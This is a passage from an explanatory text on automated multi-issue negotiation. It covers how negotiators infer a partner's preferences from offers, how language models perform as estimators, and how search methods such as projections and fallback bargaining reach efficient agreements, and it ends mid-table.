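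Sarabando and colleagues recommend combining the approaches. The mediator first uses the linear programmes to rule out offers, then uses the central preferences or the shares to choose among the rest, and recalculates if a party refuses. Their evidence for this order comes from a single negotiation with 70 offers. In any negotiation, though, if the limits are true and the value functions are additive, no offer that the first step discards as definitely dominated can be efficient.

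## How can a partner's preferences be inferred from their offers?

Many of the limits on Amstore's weights came from offers that Amstore had made. Offers are good evidence because the other side might accept them, so a party has reason to avoid proposing terms it dislikes. But an offer doesn't show why a party chose it, so Nelson has to assume something about how Amstore bargains to infer its weights from its offers. The main inference methods differ mostly in what they assume about how a party bargains.

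### What the order of offers reveals

A fairly mild assumption is that a party concedes steadily, and so prefers its earlier offers to its later ones. Each such pair then puts a linear limit on its weights. Amstore proposed offer 8 before offer 17 and offer 20 before offer 31, which gave the mediator two limits on its weights p, d and t for price, design and time:

d < 0.143p + 0.1t and t < 0.39p

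Substituting the second of these two limits into the first shows that d is below 0.182p. The weights must sum to 1, and their sum is less than p + 0.182p + 0.39p, so p must be above 0.63. In the same way, d must be below 0.125 and t below 0.29. Nelson can therefore tell from four offers that price matters more to Amstore than design and time combined. Amstore's true weights, 0.7 for price, 0.1 for design and 0.2 for time, fall within these limits.

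Suppose Amstore had proposed offer 17 before offer 8. These offers are worth 88 and 90 points to Amstore, so a slightly careless negotiator could easily do this. Nelson would reverse the first limit and conclude that d is greater than 0.143p + 0.1t. At Amstore's true weights, the right-hand side is 0.12 and d is 0.1. The limit therefore excludes the true weights, and no later offer can reverse that.

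Amstore might also mislead Nelson on purpose. If it insists on the improved design early on, Nelson may think that it cares a great deal about the design and accept a lower price when Amstore drops the demand. A false limit alerts Nelson to the problem only if it contradicts the true ones and leaves no admissible weights.

### Counting changes and repetitions

Negotiation software often uses a cruder method that doesn't require the partner to concede steadily. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues examined the preference models in programs from the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Many were frequency models, which use the rules of thumb that a party rarely changes its position on issues that matter to it and that the levels it proposes most often are the ones it likes best.

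Some of these models estimate an issue's weight from how often its level stays the same between offers. Others use the share of offers that contain the issue's most common level. Here is what simple versions of both would make of Amstore's offers 8, 17, 20 and 31, taken in that order:

| Issue | Levels proposed | Times unchanged | Weight from unchanged levels | Weight from most common level | True weight |
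|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10, 10.5, 10.5, 11 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Design | basic, improved, improved, improved | 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| Time | 20, 22, 25, 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.2 |

Both versions rank design first, although Amstore cares about it least. Design has only two levels, so it often stays the same by chance. The counts also suggest that Amstore prefers a price of 10.5 to one of 10, because it proposed 10.5 twice.

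Four offers are too few for this method. Programs can exchange hundreds of offers before a deadline, and counting them takes almost no computing time. Baarslag and colleagues point out that even with hundreds of offers, the rules of thumb depend on the partner's strategy and on how the partner's value is spread across issues and levels.

### Weighing candidate profiles

A Bayesian model starts from a list of candidate preference profiles and gives each a probability. After every offer, it raises the probability of the profiles that would have made the offer likely. One odd offer doesn't rule out a profile, as it could under a strict limit.

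Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov introduced a widely used version in 2008. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, build on it and give the likelihood of an offer x under a candidate profile h as

P(x | h) ∝ exp(−(V(x; h) − u)² / 2σ²)

V(x; h) is the value of offer x to a partner with profile h, and u is the partner's assumed aspiration level at that moment. The spread σ sets how far from u the value of the partner's offers may plausibly fall. An offer therefore supports the profiles under which its value is close to u.

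Suppose Nelson considers two profiles for Amstore equally likely. Price matters most in profile A, while price and design matter equally in profile B. Amstore proposes offer 8 (a price of 10, the basic design and 20 days). It is early in the talks, so Nelson assumes Amstore is aiming for 95 points, with a spread of 20.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on price, design and time | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
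| Probability before the offer | 50% | 50% |
| Value of offer 8 to Amstore | 90 | 60 |
| Likelihood of offer 8 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Probability after the offer | 82% | 18% |

Nelson calculates the last row by multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood and dividing each product by the sum of the two. The result makes sense because a party that cared as much about design as about price would be unlikely to ask for the basic design in an early offer.

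The update changes what Nelson should propose. Suppose he wants at least 70 points for himself and, subject to that, the offer with the highest expected value for Amstore. Two offers are in contention:

| Offer | Nelson | Amstore, profile A | Amstore, profile B | Expected before | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (11, basic, 22 days) | 72 | 63 | 44 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| 46 (11.5, improved, 23 days) | 70 | 51 | 70 | 60.6 | 54.5 |

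After hearing from Amstore, Nelson proposes offer 38 instead of offer 46. Since profile A is the true one, the change gives Nelson 2 more points and Amstore 12 more.

If Amstore then proposes offer 17, Nelson learns almost nothing more. That offer is worth 88 points under profile A and 92 under profile B, so Amstore would be about equally likely to propose it under either profile.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed aspiration level. If Nelson had thought that Amstore had already lowered its aspiration level to 65 points, offer 8 would have fitted profile B better, the probability of profile A would have fallen to 32%, and he would have stayed with offer 46. Baarslag and colleagues note that no real partner follows the assumed concession path exactly.

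The number of candidate profiles also grows quickly. Five issues can be ranked by importance in 120 ways, and three possible value curves for each issue bring the total to 29,160. Baarslag and colleagues did not test Hindriks and Tykhonov's original model, because it was not designed for more than about a thousand offers. They instead tested a scalable version that learns the weights and the values of levels separately.

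### Learning from earlier negotiations

If Nelson has dealt with similar clients before, he doesn't have to start from equal probabilities. Robert Coehoorn and Nicholas Jennings proposed in 2004 applying kernel density estimation to records of past negotiations. This technique places a small, smooth bump at each observed value and adds the bumps together. If most retail chains in Nelson's records had price weights near 0.7, the curve peaks there. He can start from that curve and adjust it as Amstore's offers arrive.

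Jazayeriy and colleagues object that this method needs data from earlier encounters, and that Bayesian learning needs prior probabilities. Both also need an assumption about how the partner concedes, usually that its aspiration level falls over time. Their own method avoids these requirements, but it needs a very well-informed partner.

### Reading the order of concession from efficient offers

When issues are divisible and values are linear, a negotiator can make efficient offers without knowing the partner's exact weights, as long as they know the greedy order, which is the order in which to concede on the issues. Jazayeriy and colleagues show that a seller can infer this order from a buyer's offers if the buyer already knows the seller's weights and makes only efficient offers.

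The two parties' greedy orders are the reverse of each other, so the seller should concede last on the issues where an efficient buyer has already conceded. The seller can find its concession order by sorting the issues by the share the buyer's offer would give it, from smallest to largest.

Take their earlier example of price, delivery and warranty, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the buyer and 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 for the seller. This time the buyer makes the offers:

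| Round | Buyer's aspiration level | Buyer's offer | Seller's share of price | Of delivery | Of warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | $118, 1 day, 24 months | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.85 | $156, 1 day, 24 months | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.75 | $193, 1 day, 24 months | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.65 | $231, 1 day, 24 months | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.55 | $250, 1 day, 21 months | 100% | 0% | 16.7% |

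For the first four rounds, the seller can tell only that price ranks last. The buyer hasn't conceded on delivery or warranty, so their shares are tied at zero. The full order (delivery, then warranty, then price) appears in round five, when the buyer has conceded everything it can on price. Price carries 0.4 of the buyer's value, so the buyer cannot reach that point while still demanding more than 0.6.

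Given the same offers, a frequency model would wrongly rank price as the buyer's least important issue, because it counts changes and the buyer keeps changing only the price. Price is actually the buyer's most important issue, but the buyer concedes on it first because it matters even more to the seller.

Until the seller knows the full order, it splits its concession evenly across the tied issues. Suppose it wants to keep a value of 0.8 after round one. It holds the price at $250 and keeps half of delivery and half of warranty, offering 7.5 days and 13.5 months. This gives the buyer a value of 0.30. While still keeping 0.8, the seller could have given the buyer 0.36 if it had known the full order, but would have given only 0.24 if it had ranked delivery and warranty in the wrong order.

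A slightly inefficient offer can reveal the order sooner, but only by luck. If the buyer opens with $113, 1 day and 23 months, the seller's shares are all different and give the correct order at once. If the buyer instead opens with $113, 2 days and 24 months, the seller wrongly puts warranty before delivery.

Jazayeriy and colleagues tested the method with these weights, making each party in turn the uninformed one. The method's offers came closer to the frontier than those of smart random trade-offs, an earlier method that learns which issues matter most to the partner. They leave open the more common case in which neither side knows the other's weights.

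### Revealing some weights and guessing the rest

Parties can also tell each other part of what they want. In *Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation with Efficient Use of Incomplete Preference Information*, Jonker and Robu let software agents bargain over a car's price and the quality of its tow bar, air conditioning, speakers and CD player. Before the talks, each agent could reveal its weights for some of these accessories. The seller's agent could then guess the buyer's other weights from how quickly the buyer lowered its demands.

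In one negotiation, the buyer reveals only its weight for the tow bar. After subtracting the weights for the tow bar and price, the seller has 0.235 to divide among the other three accessories. Between its first two offers, the buyer lowers its demand for air conditioning by two quality levels, from good to standard, and its demands for speakers and the CD player by three, from good to meagre. Jonker and Robu's rule assigns a coefficient of 3 to a drop of two levels and a coefficient of 1 to a drop of three. The estimated weight is therefore 3/5 of 0.235, or 0.141, for air conditioning and 0.047 each for speakers and the CD player. The true weights are 0.176, 0.029 and 0.029.

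The seller then concedes more on accessories that seem to matter more to the buyer than to itself. With the tow bar it moves straight from none to fairly good. Jonker, Robu and Treur (2007), in *An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information*, report the outcomes for this pair of agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Accessory weights revealed | Guessing | Buyer | Seller |
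|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | with or without | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| 1 | no | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| 1 | yes | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| 2 | no | 0.883 | 0.872 |
| 2 | yes | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| 3 | with or without | 0.914 | 0.902 |

Revealing one weight and guessing the rest left both parties better off than revealing two weights without guessing. With nothing revealed, the agents settled on standard quality for all four accessories. With one weight revealed and the rest guessed, the buyer got a better tow bar and a lower price but gave up the speakers and CD player. That agreement was very close to the Pareto frontier.

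These two agents had strongly opposed priorities, so they had a lot to gain from trade. Across all 96 test negotiations, sharing and guessing produced gains of around 10% when priorities differed on every accessory and 3–4% when they differed on two. When both parties weighted the accessories equally, there was no gain, because no trade between accessories could help both.

The coefficients came from trial and error on this one problem, so another negotiation might need different ones. A bargaining partner can also manipulate the method. When Jonker and colleagues had more than 70 students bargain against their software, about four set out to manipulate it and succeeded.

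### When a negotiator is also unsure of its own side

So far Nelson has known his own scores exactly. A program that bargains for someone else often lacks that person's exact scores, because few people can write down a value function. They may be able to rank some sample offers instead.

*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) presents an agent called ANESIA, designed for this situation. Before the talks, ANESIA searches for the additive value function whose ranking of the sample offers best matches the user's. During the talks, it estimates the partner's preferences with a frequency model. It then looks for offers that are efficient according to the two estimates, which it treats as exact.

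A follow-up by Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, *Pareto Bid Estimation for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation under User Preference Uncertainty*, includes the uncertainty in the search. The method keeps the 100 value functions that best fit the user's ranking. It gives each offer a low, middle and high value for the user, which are the 5th percentile, average and 95th percentile across those functions. For the partner, the middle value is the current estimate, and the low and high values come from estimates made earlier in the negotiation.

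An evolutionary algorithm then searches for efficient offers. It starts with a population of offers, combines and alters them, and keeps the best for the next generation. It compares the ranges for both parties and ranks offers that no other offer dominates highest. Among equally ranked offers, it favours those in sparsely populated parts of the frontier, so that the final set covers a wide variety of trade-offs. For this step it reduces each range to a single number, (low + 2 × middle + high)/4.

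The agent picks the offer from the set that is closest to the ideal values for both parties and furthest from the worst ones. The user's side starts with a weight of 0.6 in this choice, and the weight falls as the deadline approaches.

Bagga and colleagues compared versions with and without ranges on two problems, a holiday with 1,024 possible offers and a party with 3,072. They combined two ways of modelling the user with three ways of modelling the partner. Averaged over those six combinations, the agreements lay this far from the true frontier, with each party's value running from 0 to 1:

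| Share of offers the user ranked | Holiday, single estimates | Holiday, ranges | Party, single estimates | Party, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
| 40% | 0.160 | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| 60% | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.095 |

Ranges brought the agreements closer to the frontier in 26 of the 36 individual comparisons and moved them further away in six. The average improvement was modest, about 0.01 to 0.04. With ranges, a longer ranking from the user helped more. Ranking 60% of the offers instead of 20% cut the distance to the frontier by about a third. But 60% of the party offers is more than 1,800, too many to rank by hand. The simplest of the three partner models gave the lowest distance on each problem, 0.08 for the holiday and 0.06 for the party.

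These distances also leave out failed negotiations, so an agent that holds out for excellent deals can look very efficient. In a separate tournament, where users ranked only 10 or 20 offers, the new agent got the highest average value from its agreements. On the party problem, however, it reached agreement only about 25% of the time, compared with 60–72% for its three rivals. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, its average value with 10 ranked offers was about 0.23, against 0.39 to 0.46 for the others.

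### Does a better model lead to a better deal?

Modelling a partner's preferences doesn't always improve a negotiator's results. Baarslag and colleagues point out that the top three programs in the 2010 and 2011 competitions didn't model the partner, yet they beat programs that did. A poor model can lead a negotiator to make offers that the partner dislikes. Under a real-time deadline, updating the model also takes time that the program could have used to exchange more offers.

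Comparing whole negotiation programs can't show how much their models of the partner's preferences help, because the programs also differ in how fast they concede and when they accept. Baarslag and colleagues took the models out of the competition programs and put each into the same set of negotiators. Each negotiator generated offers of similar value to itself and used the model only to pick the one that seemed best for the partner. A version with perfect knowledge of the partner's preferences showed the most a model could contribute, and a version with no model served as the baseline. They ran 17,920 matches over seven negotiation problems, each with between 27 and 188,160 possible offers. Some matches were limited by time and others by the number of rounds, to separate the effect of a model's accuracy from that of the time it took to run.

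Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, report that a simple frequency model came quite close to perfect knowledge in an analysis by Baarslag and others. They used that model in their own agent, which won a simulated tournament with a payoff 5.1% above the runner-up's. Much of that margin came from automatically tuning the agent's whole strategy. Still, crude counts seem to be good enough when programs exchange many offers and need the model only to choose among offers already acceptable to them.

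### Language models as estimators

Negotiators' remarks can also reveal preferences that their offers leave unclear. In Konishi and colleagues' method, a language model turns remarks into statements such as "prefers price", and a Bayesian model combines these with the offers. The method sets the likelihood that a party stresses an issue equal to that issue's weight. If Amstore stressed price after making offer 8, the likelihoods would be 0.7 under profile A and 0.4 under profile B, and Nelson's confidence in profile A would rise from 82% to 89%. The method assumes that remarks are broadly truthful.

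Konishi and colleagues tested it on a negotiation among six parties about building a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. The next table gives the average squared error of the lead party's estimates. It also shows how often all six parties agreed, first when only the lead party modelled the others and then when every party did. Each agreement rate comes from 500 runs with GPT-4.1.

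| Source of the estimates | Error | Full agreement, leader models | Full agreement, all model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers only, Bayesian | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| Offers and remarks, Bayesian | 159 | 46% | 62% |
| Language model estimates scores directly | 163 | 40% | 32% |

Without any explicit modelling, the parties reached full agreement in 37% of runs. When everyone modelled the others, using remarks as well as offers to estimate preferences raised the rate from 56% to 62%. The language model's direct estimates led to fewer agreements than estimates from offers alone, even though they were more accurate on average. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their own method did well because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties. That can't be the whole explanation, since the errors from offers alone were the most uneven of the three methods.

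Knowing a partner's priorities accurately is of little use to a negotiator who doesn't act on that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models a ranked summary of the partner's priorities before the models bargained over ten terms of a car purchase. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. Each party's outcome was scored from 0 (walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). When both sides had the summary, the sum of their scores rose only from 1.096 to 1.148. When only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.

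The models correctly identified the partner's priorities early in their written reasoning, but then conceded on those issues without asking for enough in return. Cosentino and colleagues also tried making the models name something to give and something to demand before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

One remedy is to have the language model estimate the preferences and leave the choice of terms to a solver. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this when dividing three types of camping supplies. The agent asks about the partner's priorities and updates its estimate as the talks go on. If the partner replies to an offer with a counteroffer that seems worse for the partner given the current estimate, the estimate is probably wrong, and the agent recalculates it.

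To find its next offer, the agent runs a linear programme that maximises

own score + (1 − λ) × partner's estimated score

with a cap on its own score. It sets λ near 0.9 when the partner has become greedier and near 0.3 when the partner has become more generous. Because the estimates may be off, it solves the problem repeatedly with slightly different settings. It then chooses among the best results according to how likely the partner seems to accept each one and how well it fits the agent's tactics.

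In 100 simulated negotiations against GPT-4o, the agent averaged 24.3 points when it reached a deal, compared with 20.8 for a version without this procedure. In an example that Kwon and colleagues plot, the agent's offers lie close to the frontier, while the partner's are often further away. But most of the agent's gain came at the expense of the partner, whose average fell from 16.8 to 14.5, so the joint score per deal rose by only 1.2 points. The agent also walked away from 16% of negotiations, up from 4%. Counting those failures, the two sides' combined average fell from 36.5 points to 34.2.

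## Can two parties reach the frontier without estimating each other's preferences?

Every method in the last section gave Nelson an estimate of Amstore's weights, and a wrong estimate could lead him to a wrong offer. Without an estimate, he can still search near Amstore's own offers, since those are contracts it would sign. He can also propose several contracts and see which one Amstore likes best. If both parties search like this while slowly lowering their demands, they can end up on or near the frontier without either one modeling the other's preferences.

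### How much to concede, and where to move

A new offer involves two decisions: how much value to keep, and which of the offers with that value to propose. Suppose Nelson's aspiration level is 75. Four of the 70 offers are worth exactly that to him:

| Offer | Terms | Nelson | Amstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 11, basic, 23 days | 75 | 61 |
| 50 | 11.5, basic, 20 days | 75 | 45 |
| 49 | 11.5, improved, 26 days | 75 | 35 |
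| 60 | 12, improved, 23 days | 75 | 26 |

Nelson is indifferent between them, but Amstore gets 35 points more from the first than from the last. Somefun, Gerding and La Poutré (2006), in *Efficient Methods for Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation*, build negotiating programs that use a concession strategy to set the aspiration level and a separate Pareto-search method to pick an offer at that level. Nelson can therefore bargain as hard as he likes over the level and still look for the version of the deal that suits Amstore best. This search doesn't lower his own score, and it makes Amstore more likely to accept.

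Programs that only concede miss these trades. In *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002) say their own earlier model had this limitation. It treated each issue independently and could only move by conceding, so it could not offer a higher price in return for earlier delivery.

### Proposing the nearest acceptable offer

In the orthogonal method of Somefun and colleagues, a party proposes the offer that is closest in straight-line distance to the partner's last offer, among those that meet its own aspiration level. The method is called orthogonal because the shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle.

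Suppose B supplies A with amounts x and y of two goods, neither of them negative. A's value is 2x + y, and it wants at least 2. B's cost is x + 2y, and it will bear at most 2. If B's offer leaves A short by s, A's nearest acceptable offer adds (s/5)(2, 1) to the two amounts. If A's offer exceeds B's limit by e, B subtracts (e/5)(1, 2). Starting from B's offer of (0, 1), the exchange goes like this:

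| Proposer | Offer (x, y) | A's value | B's cost | A's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| A | (0.40, 1.20) | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0 |
| B | (0.24, 0.88) | 1.36 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| A | (0.50, 1.01) | 2.00 | 2.51 | 0 |
| B | (0.39, 0.80) | 1.59 | 2.00 | 0.41 |

When A makes up a shortfall of s, B's cost rises by 0.8s. When B removes that excess, A's value falls by 0.8 × 0.8s = 0.64s. Each exchange therefore cuts the shortfall by 36%, and the offers approach (2/3, 2/3), where A's value and B's cost are both 2. Neither party has learned the other's formula. Mathematicians call this procedure alternating projections.

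The agreement is inefficient, though, because both parties would do better with the offer (1.2, 0), which gives A 2.4 and costs B only 1.2. A cares more about the first good and B can supply it more cheaply, so every efficient contract has y = 0. The projections reached an offer that both parties would accept, but the method has no step for improving on it.

### Why slow concession leads to the frontier

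B's mistake was to be too generous too soon. Suppose B had started with a cost limit of 0.5 and raised it gradually while A held out for a value of 2. No offer would have satisfied both until the limit reached 1. At that limit, only (1, 0) satisfies both, and it is efficient. Projections from B's offer of (0, 0.5) approach (1, 0) at the same rate as before. A gets the same value there as at (2/3, 2/3), and B's cost is half as large.

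The argument works in general. Let p be the first offer to meet both parties' aspiration levels as these fall smoothly. If another offer q gave both parties more than p, q would have met both levels earlier, so p couldn't have been first. Suppose instead that q gave one party more and the other the same. If preferences are strictly convex, each party likes a mixture of two contracts better than the worse of the two, and better than either if it likes them equally. So if the contracts between p and q are feasible, moving a little from p towards q would give both parties more than p, and again p couldn't have been first.

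Convexity also helps the parties find the shared offer. Somefun, Gerding and colleagues (2004), in *Automated Negotiation and Bundling of Information Goods*, note that with convex preferences and fixed aspiration levels, successive offers never move further from an offer that would satisfy both parties, if one exists. Without convexity, the search can get stuck. A buyer who would accept either a cheap basic model or an expensive deluxe one, but nothing in between, might keep proposing the basic one because it is nearer to the seller's offer, even though only the deluxe one could lead to a deal.

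A large concession can carry the parties past the first meeting point, as B's limit of 2 did. Suppose A lowers its demand by 5 points, which makes an agreement possible for the first time, and the parties agree before either concedes again. No alternative that B likes at least as much can give A 5 points more, because it would have been acceptable to both before A's concession. Small steps therefore keep the possible waste small, but the parties need enough rounds between steps to find an agreement once one becomes possible.

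The plain method can need many rounds. Smooth indifference curves are almost parallel near the point where they touch, and projecting back and forth between nearly parallel lines makes little progress. The number of rounds also depends on the units. If A and B counted the second good in tens, each exchange would cut the shortfall by about 2% instead of 36%. Scaling every issue to run from 0 to 1 avoids the most extreme mismatches in scale.

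### A faster search

Somefun and colleagues speed up the search by having one party deliberately overshoot. In their experiments, a seller and a customer negotiate a subscription to a news service, with a fixed fee and a price per article. The seller first finds the nearest tariff at its aspiration level. It then shifts the price per article up or down by a step and adjusts the fixed fee to keep its own expected revenue the same. If the customer's next offer is closer to what the seller wants, the seller keeps going in that direction and takes larger steps. If the offer is further away, the seller reverses direction and takes smaller steps.

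The joint gains in this setting come from different forecasts. Suppose the customer expects to read 10 articles whatever they cost, while the seller expects average readership to be 20 minus 0.05 times the price per article. The parties could agree on a flat fee of 1,500 or a tariff of 250 plus 100 per article. Under the tariff, the customer expects to pay 1,250, and the seller, who forecasts 15 articles, expects to receive 1,750, so each expects to be 250 better off than under the flat fee. They can't both be right, because any saving for the customer is a loss for the seller, so the tariff is efficient only according to the parties' own expectations.

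The next table gives some of the results, averaged over 5,000 simulated negotiations. Each figure is the amount the customer could still have gained without any loss to the seller. In every run the seller lowered its demand by a fixed amount each round.

| How the customer concedes | Customer plain, seller faster | Both use the faster method | Both pick at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
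| 20 per round | 14.2 | 48.0 | 27.6 |
| 80 per round | 35.2 | 72.3 | 44.5 |
| 2.5% of the remaining gap per round | 7.3 | 20.9 | 25.6 |
| Matching the seller's apparent concessions | 20.7 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

The faster method works best when only one party uses it. The seller uses the customer's replies to choose its next shift, and if the customer is also trying out shifts, the seller can't tell from those replies whether it moved the right way. Large concessions cause a similar problem, because when the customer's offer comes closer, the seller can't tell whether its own shift helped or the customer conceded. Somefun and colleagues suggest small concessions, or pauses in which neither party concedes.

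More sophisticated optimisation methods did no better. Brent's method, which narrows down an interval around the best price, worked well as long as nobody conceded, but concessions could move the best price out of the interval. The downhill simplex method doesn't need an interval, but it reacts more slowly to change and left gains of between 31 and 58 unrealised.

Random search did surprisingly well. Its inefficiency was only 3–6% of the largest possible, compared with 1–4% for the best combination. This is probably because a random proposal can succeed only if it falls where the two parties' acceptable sets overlap, and as long as that overlap is small, every offer in it is nearly efficient. Slow concession seems to account for much of the efficiency, and a good search method adds a smaller improvement.

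The 2004 paper argues that a customer would want to use the method, because the seller in the news system serves many customers and sets its concessions largely independently of any one of them. A customer who searches badly gets a less efficient deal and no extra concessions. The argument is weaker for a single bargain like Nelson's, where Amstore can watch his behavior and change its demands in response. Even in the news system, the argument covers only the choice of search method, and the customer can still concede as little as it likes.

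### Similarity when issues have no natural distance

Straight-line distance works better for prices and quantities than for designs. Suppose Amstore has proposed offer 17 (10.5, improved, 22 days) and Nelson wants at least 75 points. With every issue scaled from 0 to 1, the nearest offer Nelson would accept is offer 60 (12, improved, 23 days), at a distance of 0.77. Offer 39 is farther away, at 1.04, because switching the design counts as a move across the whole range. Yet Amstore would get 61 points from offer 39 and only 26 from offer 60.

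Faratin and colleagues instead use fuzzy similarity, which scores how alike two levels of an issue are on a scale the designer chooses for that issue. Their program starts from its own last demand and searches step by step for an offer that it values equally and that is as similar as possible to the partner's offer. The method handles discrete and continuous issues, and its average running time grows in proportion to the number of issues. However, it works only with additive values, while the orthogonal method also works with other convex preferences.

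A similarity score can also weight price more heavily than design. If Nelson summed the differences between offers using Amstore's true weights, offer 39 would be closest to offer 17. But he would then need to know something about Amstore's priorities, so a good similarity measure requires part of the preference model that the method was meant to avoid.

### Several offers at once

Nelson could send all four of his 75-point offers and ask Amstore to choose. Amstore would pick offer 39, and Nelson would find the efficient one without knowing anything about Amstore's weights.

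*A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2008) turns this into a method for continuous issues, where a party can't list all its equally good offers. The proposer takes the best offer it received in the previous round and finds the closest point on its own indifference surface. It proposes that point along with several others chosen at random nearby. The partner accepts one of them, or uses the best one to make its own set of offers in the same way. In the paper's experiments, agents with complex preferences and no information about each other reached agreements close to the frontier without a mediator.

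The random offers help because the partner compares them directly. Since all the offers have equal value to the proposer, the partner's choice shows which direction the partner prefers, which the proposer would have to guess after a single offer. However, the partner must evaluate more offers in each round, and the number needed to cover every direction rises with the number of issues.

Parallel offers can also handle a discrete choice. In the 2004 news system, customers could choose headlines or full articles for each category of news. Ten categories allow 1,024 combinations, but the customer's agent opened only 11 parallel negotiations. One covered headlines for every category, and each of the others included full articles for one more category than the last, added in order of how much the customer expected to read. The first deal reached set both the tariff and the quality.

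### More than two parties

Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2013), in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, extend the projection method to any number of parties. Each party in turn takes a weighted average of everyone's latest offers and proposes the point on its current indifference surface closest to that average. Zheng and colleagues assume strictly concave utilities and prove that the parties will reach an agreement if the set of offers acceptable to all of them has an interior, meaning it is more than a single point or a thin edge. If all the parties lower their demands to their reservation values in finite time, they can also agree in finite time.

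These theorems guarantee agreement, and agreement can be inefficient, as the contract at (2/3, 2/3) was. For evidence on quality, Zheng and colleagues ran simulations and compared the parties' joint utility with that of the Nash bargaining solution:

| Parties | Average rounds | Joint utility relative to the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 86 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 97 | 0.90 |

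The number of rounds grows slowly after the first few parties. A ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show that the agreements were inefficient.

They also give the parties a reason to keep conceding. Each party tracks how much each of the others' offers has improved for it, and concedes in proportion to the smallest improvement. In one simulation with five parties, one stopped conceding, the others stopped in response within a few rounds, and the talks failed although acceptable agreements existed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that conceding is rational, since a breakdown is never better than a deal. That is a good argument against refusing to concede at all, but it is less clear that it would deter a party from conceding slightly less than the others.

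### Working down two ranked lists

When there is a finite set of offers, the parties can use rankings instead of distances. In Brams and Kilgour's *Fallback Bargaining*, each party ranks all the offers and starts a list with its first choice. The parties then all add their second choices, then their third, and so on until some offer is on every list.

If the rankings have no ties, that offer is efficient. Any offer that dominated it would rank higher for both parties, so they would both have reached it earlier. With ties, the parties can agree on a dominated offer, because a party that gets 90 points from both offer 8 and offer 15 may happen to list offer 8 first.

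Nelson and Amstore each have to go down 33 places in their rankings to find an offer on both lists. Nelson's top 33 offers are all worth at least 64 to him, and Amstore's are all worth at least 65 to it. The only offer on both lists is offer 27 (10.5, basic, 25 days), worth 64 to Nelson and 67 to Amstore. With 70 offers in total, the two lists must overlap by the time each has 36, so the result is never far below the middle of either party's ranking.

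*Fallback bargaining* describes the rule as maximising the smallest satisfaction of any bargainer, where satisfaction depends only on an offer's position in the ranking. With more than two parties, the rule can pass over the first choice of a majority. An offer's position also depends on which other offers are ranked. If Nelson and Amstore ranked only the 14 offers that give Nelson at least 60 points and Amstore at least 50, both would reach offers 37 and 38 at the sixth place, and they would need another way to choose between them. Removing offers that one party would have refused anyway would therefore improve Nelson's result by at least 4 points. A bargainer can also mark the point in its ranking below which it prefers no deal, and if the parties have no offer in common by then, the talks end in an impasse.

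The computer scientist Dave de Jonge built a negotiation strategy called MiCRO on a similar idea. A program using it ranks the possible offers by their value to itself and proposes the best one first. It moves to the next offer only if the partner has made at least as many different offers as it has, and otherwise repeats an old one. It accepts any offer at least as good for it as the one it would propose next. The strategy doesn't model the partner's preferences or take a deadline into account. In two-party problems from the automated negotiation competitions, it did well against far more elaborate programs, which led de Jonge to question whether those problems were hard enough to be a useful test.

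If Nelson and Amstore both used MiCRO, with Nelson going first, they would agree on offer 27 after 64 or 65 proposals. Neither could gain by ceasing to make proposals, because the other would then stop conceding.

But MiCRO counts new offers regardless of how good they are. If Amstore knew Nelson's ranking, it could leave out offer 27 and propose offers 34, 43 and 35 after its other favourites. Nelson would reject all three, since each is worth less to him than his own next proposal, and would keep moving down his list. He would soon reach offer 26, which gives Amstore 72 points instead of 67. Without knowing the ranking, Amstore would risk Nelson accepting one of the three offers, two of which are worth only 55 points to Amstore.

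Long lists are a bigger obstacle. With ten issues of seven levels each, two parties with opposed interests might have to work through about 141 million offers apiece. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, shorten the search by settling the issues as branches of a tree. Each party chooses the branch that could still lead to its best outcome, without seeing the other's choices. A branch splits into the levels of the next issue only when both parties have chosen it, though not necessarily in the same round. With the issues in the order price, design and time, Nelson and Amstore would proceed as follows:

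| Round | Nelson chooses | Amstore chooses | Chosen by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | |
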